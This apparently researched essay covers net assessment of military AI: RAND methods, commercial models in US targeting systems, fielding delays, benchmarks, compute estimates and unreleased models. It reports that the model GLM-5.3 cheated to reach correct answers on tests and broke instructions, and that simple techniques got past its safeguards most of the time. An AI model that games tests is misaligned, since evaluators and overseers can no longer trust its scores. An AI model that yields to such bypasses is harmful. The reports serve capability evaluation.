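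The next three steps combine the forecasts into possible subsystems and weapons for chosen future years. Hawxhurst looked five to fifty years ahead. That range may suit an airframe, but forecasts for AI models, which their makers replace within months, are mostly guesswork after the first few years. Step thirteen ranks technologies by their effect on the mission to guide funding. The ranking is less useful when companies fund the research themselves, although officials could still use it to decide what to buy or test.

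In the last step, the assessor explains why the two countries made different choices. Hawxhurst would first check whether their military missions differed, then consider a foreign breakthrough, a mistake in the assessment or faulty data. With privately developed technology, another possible explanation is that a firm neglected a militarily useful capability because few customers wanted it.

### RAND's 2024 version

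Fifty years later, Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024) described in *Net Technical Assessment* a new procedure that RAND had developed for the Pentagon. In 2021 and 2022, they and their partners applied it to seventeen topics, including artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. Following Marshall, they judged each technology by what it could do in a given scenario, rather than simply declaring the country with the higher technical score the winner.

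Specialists at five non-profit and university-linked research organisations, including MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, began by dividing a broad field into three to twelve technologies and describing the state of the art in each. These organisations could study any AI model on public sale, but they would need the companies' cooperation to study internal models.

RAND then compares countries on four measures:

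- scientific papers among the most cited tenth in their year
- patents, adjusted for quality
- the number of organisations publishing or patenting in the field
- how densely those organisations collaborate on papers

These measures suit a field spread over many universities and laboratories. They could badly understate the strength of a country whose best technology belongs to three secretive companies, because those companies may publish little, add only three to the count of organisations, and never write papers together. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that open sources miss trade secrets. They supplement the four measures with research on each country's industry, which is probably more useful for frontier AI.

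Military operators, strategists, regional experts and technical specialists then meet for a one-day workshop. They consider three scenarios, from peacetime competition to major combat, and propose uses for the technology. Each participant scores every proposal from 0 to 5 for operational advantage and for how soon forces could have it. Where the scores differ widely, participants explain their reasoning and vote again. This method works for commercial products as well as government ones, but it doesn't score whether the owner would supply the technology. A proposed use of a model could score 5 on both measures even if the company's terms forbade it. Adding a third score for assured access would be an easy improvement.

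Finally, intelligence officials review the draft, mainly in a two-hour video conference several weeks later. RAND relies on this step to correct for secrets missing from the public data. The review concentrates on competitors' technology, plans and countermeasures, so it may reveal what a Chinese company is hiding. It is much less likely to reveal what an American company has built but not released, so an assessment could have better information on the foreign side than on the American side.

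RAND's worked example shows that the workshop is useful, because a country can lead the world in a technology and gain almost no military advantage from it. The first stage found that China clearly led in quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys that exposes eavesdroppers. Participants then tried to use it in the three scenarios and found little advantage for either side, because it protects a signal from interception but not from disruption, and there were good alternatives.

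Schmid and colleagues warn that their results hold only while the state of the art and the security situation stay roughly the same, and they recommend regular updates. They designed the process to cover several technologies in less than a year, to fit the Pentagon's annual budget cycle. That is slow for frontier AI, since the best model at the time of the workshop may no longer be the best when officials read the report.

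## How much military capability now comes from commercial AI companies?

American forces used a commercial language model in a large air campaign in 2026, mostly to sort intelligence and help plan strikes. Officials have published how many people used the software and how many targets the campaign hit, but nothing that separates the model's contribution from that of the aircraft, munitions and other software. Better evidence exists on how long such models take to reach the forces, and that delay may affect the military balance more than the quality of the newest model.

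### Private and public spending

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The federal government spent about $4.2 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to estimates in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). About $2.4 billion of this went to programmes devoted to AI, and the rest to AI work within other programmes. The Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, accounted for roughly $850 million. The White House requested only $2.8 billion across the government for 2026.

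The private figure for 2025 is about 68 times the federal one, but they measure different things. The private figure covers money that AI companies of every kind raised from investors, but not what a firm like Google spends from its own revenue. The federal figure covers research, but not purchases of finished models. A buyer can also use a model without matching what its developer spends. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Two months later Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single funding round.

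Budget labels give little indication of how much military capability comes from commercial AI companies. The Pentagon's 2026 request included $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", but more than four-fifths of it was for aerial drones and maritime craft, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). For 2027, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Edwards's *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (2026). That is seven times the federal AI research budget for 2025, but the request covers data centres, supercomputers and chips, along with a fund for energy, manufacturing, communications and logistics.

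Comparisons between countries have the same problem. American private investment in 2025 was 23 times China's, yet the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on the measure cited in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This is partly because the private total omits Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The 2.7 per cent lead doesn't measure the gap in military capability either, since a small difference in average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks.

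Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that it is mainly companies that can develop new models and know their strengths and weaknesses. A Pentagon research budget of $850 million could not produce a competitor to the companies' best models, so for now the armed forces depend on what they can buy.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The main example of wartime use is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that the data-analysis company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Computer-vision models, which the military has trained for this purpose, mark possible targets.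 A user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike.

Palantir supplies Anthropic's Claude within Maven through a software layer that lets staff question the system in ordinary language, search documents and build automated assistants. A former technology chief for Maven said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts develop courses of action. The Washington Post reported that the combined system suggests targets, tracks logistics and summarises intelligence from the field, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

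The air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools and had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The total reached 13,000 in 38 days. At one point Maven's users were consuming about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use had risen roughly 45-fold. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this activity produced.

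Claims about Maven's effect are large and hard to check. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He was describing his own programme. Later in the statement he said the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". He may have meant different stages of the process, but he didn't define either one.

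CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces could strike in a day. An intelligence official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that language models make targeting another five times faster, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the same book for a rate of 5,000 targets a day. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 a day. If the software could prepare thousands, something else limited the campaign after its opening hours, such as a shortage of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting, and a better model would have added few strikes.

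The most concrete comparison comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks, and Palantir announced its agreement to put it there only in November 2024. Nearly all of the reduction in staff must therefore have come from computer vision and from putting the data in one place, rather than from frontier AI.

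Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of such speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Defense One (2026) carried the criticism that faster targeting had no clear link to the aims of the war. Both could be right, but the criticism matters more by Marshall's standard, which defines power as the ability to achieve an aim against a given opponent. Faster targeting also leaves less time to catch stale information. On the first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date, though Breaking Defense does not attribute the choice of target to AI.

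### The reported use in Venezuela

Much less is known about the January 2026 raid on Caracas, in which US forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that the US military had used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Axios then reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about the model's use, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

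The reports say Claude helped to plan and carry out the raid, but they don't identify its task, and CSIS could point only to an unspecified Palantir system. Claude could have summarised documents the week before or guided decisions during the raid, which would be very different contributions. The episode is fair evidence that a commercial model was used in a secret operation, but it shows almost nothing about what the model added.

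### From contract to use

The fielding delay has several steps, some of which can overlap. The first is contracting, which the Pentagon has made much faster. Stanley reported that his office can now award some flexible agreements, which used to take years, in as little as 45 days. Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that the Pentagon had engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI by July 2025.

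The next step is security accreditation, in which officials check that the software and the computers running it will protect government data. This can take months even for unclassified work, as it did for OpenAI's ChatGPT. In June 2026 the company expected ChatGPT to join the GenAI.mil portal in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). That was more than thirteen months after the Pentagon had engaged OpenAI, but the earlier agreement was for national security missions rather than a general portal, so accreditation probably explains only part of the interval.

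For secret work, the company or a partner also has to install the model on classified computers, which are separate from the public internet. The military used Claude against Iran about fifteen months after the announcement that it would go onto classified networks, and it was still the only frontier model available on them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using others. On 1 May 2026, after the campaign, the Pentagon expanded its list of authorised vendors from one to eight. The new companies could then begin installing and connecting their models, but Maven's users still had to wait for that work to be done.

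Integration connects the model to the data and tools that staff use. Central Command's version of Maven already drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and each needs a working link and rules about who may see what. The Pentagon's attempt to replace Claude suggests how long such work takes. After a dispute over terms of use, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. In September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Because the networks, data links and experienced users were already in place, this schedule is a better guide to changing suppliers than to starting from nothing. It also followed a political deadline, and engineers might have needed more or less time.

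The military learns through testing where a model fails on military tasks. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that a month is too short to discover how a model fails, and that operators will avoid a model they don't trust. If they are right, the rule could get models installed sooner but delay their effective use.

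Training and doctrine come last and are easy to overlook. GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, but the department had trained only about 30,000 people, or one for every forty users. Doctrine covers when a commander may rely on a model's output, who has to check it, and how units should change the way they fight when they have the model. It has no specific completion date. Maven began in 2017, but the deputy defense secretary did not order it made a program of record until March 2026. A program of record is formally approved and has its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

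These examples point to two different delays. Putting a first model into a new setting took more than a year for Claude and ChatGPT, and Maven's development took much longer. Replacing one model with another seems to take months, and the Pentagon wants to do it in weeks. An assessor should estimate the two delays separately, because a country that has completed the first deployment can benefit from each new model much sooner.

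### Bottlenecks

The Pentagon's Responsible AI programme is supposed to make AI safe to use and speed its adoption by giving troops good reason to trust the software. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme. The office that oversees it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

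The programme's coordinating council also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO findings. Air Force officials told the auditors that during this gap they had trouble getting other parts of the department to share their practices. This is a small example of how poor coordination slows adoption after the technology has arrived.

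Testing staff are scarce too. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. The department also hasn't settled who belongs to its AI workforce, and GAO still lists its recommendation that the department assign someone to determine this as open.

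Evaluator vacancies do not necessarily lengthen the delay, because under a 30-day rule the Pentagon may deploy models on time and discover their faults in operations. An assessor who looked only at deployment dates would then record fast adoption, even though the forces had mostly moved the risk to a later stage.

Hiring more staff cannot fix a shortage of computing power. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear, ahead of anything the adversary might do, was whether the department could keep up with demand. New infrastructure normally takes three to five years to build, so the Pentagon plans to use commercial capacity while it builds its own, including centres meant to train very large models on classified data. The location of the computers also matters. The Cipher Brief reported that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access only through the cloud, so troops cannot build the models into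 weapons or use them after an enemy cuts the connection. Iran attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, so a military that depends on rented computers may have to defend them.

### Does the faster adopter beat the better model?

Many defence specialists think adoption matters more than model quality. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over openly available Chinese models at three to seven months, and argues that this lead has little military value because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to operational data. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who makes a similar point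 by saying that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Pruet, Makanju and their colleagues work for OpenAI, which sells to the Pentagon and would gain from faster adoption, but Danzig's argument does not depend on that.

The same arithmetic as for the Soviet lag in computing supports his argument. If a military takes longer than its rival to field a model, the extra time comes off its companies' lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and US forces take thirteen months to field a model, about as long as ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil. A rival that needs only six months would field an equivalent model at the same time, and one that needs three would field it three months earlier, even though its companies are behind.

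The result changes if both sides become good at replacing models. If each can install a new one in a month, the delays cancel out and the full seven-month lead carries over to the forces. The case for adoption is therefore strongest while militaries are still building their platforms and whenever they try a new use, such as running models on drones. It also relies on Estes's condition that the weaker model is good enough. Several companies' models can probably summarise intelligence reports well, but fielding the second-best model quickly achieves very little if only the best one can perform the task.

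Some capabilities, most clearly finding flaws in software, may need hardly any integration. A small team can give a model the code of a program that a rival uses, ask it to look for weaknesses, and test the results on its own copy. The team doesn't need live intelligence feeds, battlefield networks or thousands of trained soldiers. Pruet and colleagues say it is an open question how far AI will reduce the resources needed for cyberattacks. If the reduction is large, a few months' lead in models could matter before either army has changed how it works.

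Scientific research is a weaker example. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, which could expose submarines to detection decades earlier than their designers expected. The research could proceed without changes to the fleet, but a navy would still have to build the sensors and install them at sea, so most of the delay in fielding them would remain.

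An attacker who finds a software flaw usually still has to get into the right network, stay there undetected and know what the system controls, and the flaw becomes useless once the defender repairs it. Defence takes more integration, because defenders have to install the repair on every affected machine, including old military systems that are hard to take out of service, so an attacker can benefit from a better model sooner. A company could use an internal model to find such flaws before any government agency had access to the model. How soon the government could act on the flaws would then depend mostly on when the company chose to disclose them.

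## What can be measured about a company's AI, and what stays hidden?

Outside assessors can test the models that companies release, estimate the companies' computing capacity and track their spending. These measures are fairly informative about released models but not very informative about internal ones. Their results also differ widely. In 2026 the American lead over China was about 3 per cent on one measure and 25-fold on another.

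### Scores and percentage gaps

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily.

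Percentage gaps also shrink as both sides approach full marks. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and its successors scored 88.7 per cent in 2024 and 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 per cent without cheating. MMLU could therefore no longer measure the models' continued improvement.

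The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) uses a scale that partly corrects for this. Every 400 points on it multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half its tasks has odds of 1 to 1. Another 400 points raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91 per cent, and 400 more raises them to 100 to 1, or 99 per cent. The first step adds 41 percentage points and the second only 8, though both multiply the odds by ten.

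The choice of tasks matters even more. On 23 July 2026, the day the 6 per cent figure appeared, the American and British governments published a test of hacking ability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent, while a group of top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The report did not name the American models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Still, an assessor who relied on the general index would have badly underestimated the American lead in a field with military uses.

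### Months behind

Other evaluators measure the gap in time. They look for an American model that performed about as well as a Chinese one and compare the release dates:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − release date of the matching US model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates AI models for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index, from the research group Epoch AI. The figures for GLM-5.2 below are the differences between the dates of models that CAISI found similar.

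| Chinese model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | Overall, by CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Overall, by CAISI: similar to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Cyber, by CAISI: similar to Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, released August 2026 | Cyber, by Barry | 6–7 months |

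The two cyber figures conflict. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February 2026, about when Opus 4.6 appeared, so Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 roughly where CAISI put its predecessor, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at writing attacks. The difference presumably comes from the choice of tests. An uncertainty of two or three months is large when the lead is only about six months, and it could change the conclusion about which side's forces get a capability first.

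All these Chinese models are open-weight, so foreigners can test them easily. The table doesn't cover any models that Chinese companies keep private. A CNAS report gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). That range is probably a fairer statement of what anyone outside the companies knows.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and has since become CAISSI, after the Trump administration adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI). Its latest published evaluation of a Chinese model, released on 17 September 2026, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues also tested the model themselves and concluded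 that it can build complete attacks without human help. They published their tests through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

The joint British and American test used ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers recorded how many tasks reached each milestone, which is more useful than a pass or fail because a skilled human could finish an attack that the model had only started. NIST reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June.

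A high score on one cyber test can hide a weaker result on another, as in Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company gave the model 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. The model still trailed both at exploiting flaws, although it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 24.4. That 54.4 is not directly comparable with CAISI's 32 for Kimi K3, because Z.ai pooled what the model achieved across three revisions of each task, and different rules about attempts, tools and time can change a score substantially.

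CAISI also has a political interest in its results. After its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Even so, CAISI's later findings were less favorable to American AI. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was behind even older American models at cyber and software tasks, according to NIST, but that the later GLM-5.2 was only months behind. Testers with different interests have also found that Z.ai's GLM models are improving. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores show a similar rise.

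Cheating can inflate a model's test scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but that it also broke instructions and cheated to reach correct answers. A model that finds the answer key gets the same score as one that solves the problem, but it would have no answer key when attacking a real target. Testers therefore have to read the records of what the model did as well as the final scores.

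Some of CAISI's work concerns safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. This finding matters for crime but very little for the military balance, because an army running an open-weight model on its own computers can get around the safeguards anyway.

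### Which tests come closer to military tasks?

General benchmarks mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, such as answering an exam question or repairing a program. A military staff works with incomplete and sometimes false information against an enemy who reacts, and may not learn for weeks whether its plan was good. The CNAS report tries to judge military usefulness from SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair test on which the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 scored about 50 to 56 per cent, 5 to 10 points behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It concludes that such models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy use and slow responses have limited their deployment. Software repair scores are poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right.

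A model's general score is an uncertain guide to how well it does even civilian office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its general index.

Cyber tests come closest to measuring something a military could use, because a working exploit is most of what a cyberweapon needs. ExploitBench covers only part of an attack, because it gives the model the flaw to exploit, while Irregular's multistage tests cover more. Biology tests are further from practical use. According to the CNAS report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test where the human average was 22.6 per cent, but a good score doesn't show that anyone could do the laboratory work.

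For planning and intelligence, the most useful tests would be uplift tests, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. CAISI has drafted guidance on them, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027. A military version could give two similar staffs the same scenario, let only one use the model, and compare their speed, their mistakes and how their plans fared in a war game. The Army's exercises with Maven were a step in this direction, but they tested a whole platform rather than a frontier model. American testers could repeat the trial with a Chinese open-weight model. The result would show what the model can contribute, but not how well a Chinese staff would use it, because the officers would still be American.

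### Computing capacity

Analysts often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by 1,979 trillion, the figure for Nvidia's H100, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's best guess.

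The size of the American lead over China depends heavily on what is measured. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data centre electrical capacity in the United States, about 2.3 times China's total of a little over 24. They note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare chip production and expect Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The electrical capacity figures probably understate the American advantage in AI, because they include data centres of every kind and ignore how much computing each watt supports. The chip production figures probably overstate it, because Nvidia sells to much of the world and Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

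In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* compared one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and Huawei documents to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. Its computing capacity was about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

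A satellite image can show a building and its power supply, but not who is using the computers inside or for what. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users. Computing capacity is also hard to assign to a company, because cloud providers own virtually all the computers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and a Chinese company can rent machines abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers.

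Counting the operations a chip can perform leaves out its memory and its links to other chips, which matter a lot for running AI agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an Epoch AI index that includes memory and links, while the count of operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Can training compute stand in for capability?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI has called it "a useful proxy" for capability, and larger training runs have generally produced better models. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks. An assessor who trusted this proxy could estimate a secret model's strength from the size of the computers that trained it.

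People often overestimate the computing power used to train Anthropic's models, according to the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. He wrote on X in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar correction in early 2025, when it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison (2025). At almost the same time as McCandlish's post, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

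One outside estimator's response shows where the error can come from. Vladimir Nesov had worked out the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from the likely profit margin on running them. After the announcement he revised his assumptions in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

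Parameters here are the weights the model uses for each token. Nesov had assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter are more likely, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 0.7 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of his first estimate. Neither of his original assumptions had looked unreasonable, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked them.

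Nesov now gives a lower figure for the computing power behind such a model, about 25,000 H100s. At 2 kilowatts each, a generous allowance for the chip and its share of the server, they would need 50 megawatts. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts, so it could probably train one too, unless Huawei's chips needed nearly six times as much power for the same work. It would have little spare power for less efficient chips if the model were larger. Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 operations possible for Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and doing that many in the same time would take about 100,000 H100s and up to 200 megawatts.

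A data centre with 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity may therefore be enough to train a model close to the frontier, if the company knows the methods. Total capacity is better evidence of how many experiments a country's companies can run to develop those methods, and how many copies of a model they can then operate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument, predicting that China would match American models while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. Judging by McCandlish's figures, training compute is a poor way to rank individual models, especially across companies with different methods.

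### Spending and staff

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Comparable figures for China are harder to get because the largest tenant of Chinese data centres doesn't file the annual report that American stock markets require, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

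These sums show how fast a company is growing but not what it is building. The same budget pays for serving customers, running experiments and training the next model. The prices of chips and rented computing time also differ between companies and countries. An assessor who adds a cloud provider's investment to the rent an AI company pays it may count the same machines twice.

Staff numbers are an even weaker measure. There is no standard definition of an AI researcher, and a few people who know how to make training more efficient may matter more than hundreds of others. Headcount also leaves out the growing share of research done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Knowing the share of research done by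 AI could help an assessor judge how quickly the next model might arrive.

### Released and internal models

Companies test new models before release and may hold one back because it is too dangerous or too expensive to run. Kaplan's charts included three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by 4 December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier that included its own unreleased November model.

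Both companies published pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. It does not reflect the second stage, when the model learns to write code, solve scientific problems and carry out instructions. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly at a military task. The disclosures were also voluntary, so an assessor cannot count on more.

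Some models are available outside the company but not on general sale. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave selected cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An assessor who looked only at products on sale would have missed this model.

Internal models also distort estimates of the lag, which start from release dates:

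lag in what companies hold = lag in released models + US time before release − Chinese time before release

Suppose the American model was released six months before the Chinese one. If the American company held its model for four months before release and the Chinese company held its model for one, the real lag is nine months. If the Chinese company instead held its model for seven months, the lag is only three. Outsiders rarely know either waiting time, and they would need access to company records to find out.

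### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

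The first public sign came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and officials coordinated their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

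Before 2 December, none of the usual measures would have revealed the findings. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but outsiders could not test the unreleased models. Computing capacity and spending do not show which problems a company has set its models. The nearest public clue was probably Anthropic's recent work on lattice cryptography, which underlies the main post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, so the papers could have alerted an assessor to the general ability but directed attention to the wrong part of cryptography.

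Much of what an assessor would need is still secret. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and their statement does not indicate how much computing power an attack would take. A flaw that lets an intelligence agency read a rival's messages within a day could change the military balance, but one that only somewhat reduces the computing power needed for an impractical attack might have no military effect for years.

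The companies' behaviour is some evidence that the problem is serious. Both have brought their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, even though doing so is expensive and disruptive. The two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make them too, and the statement warns that American companies are not the only ones doing this research. The secret will become less valuable as governments and businesses change their systems, though messages already intercepted may remain exposed.

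American officials learned of the weaknesses because the companies reported them. An official with those reports could have included the findings in a net assessment months, or perhaps only weeks, before anyone relying on public measures. The companies are withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the companies kept the findings to themselves or how much warning the government had.

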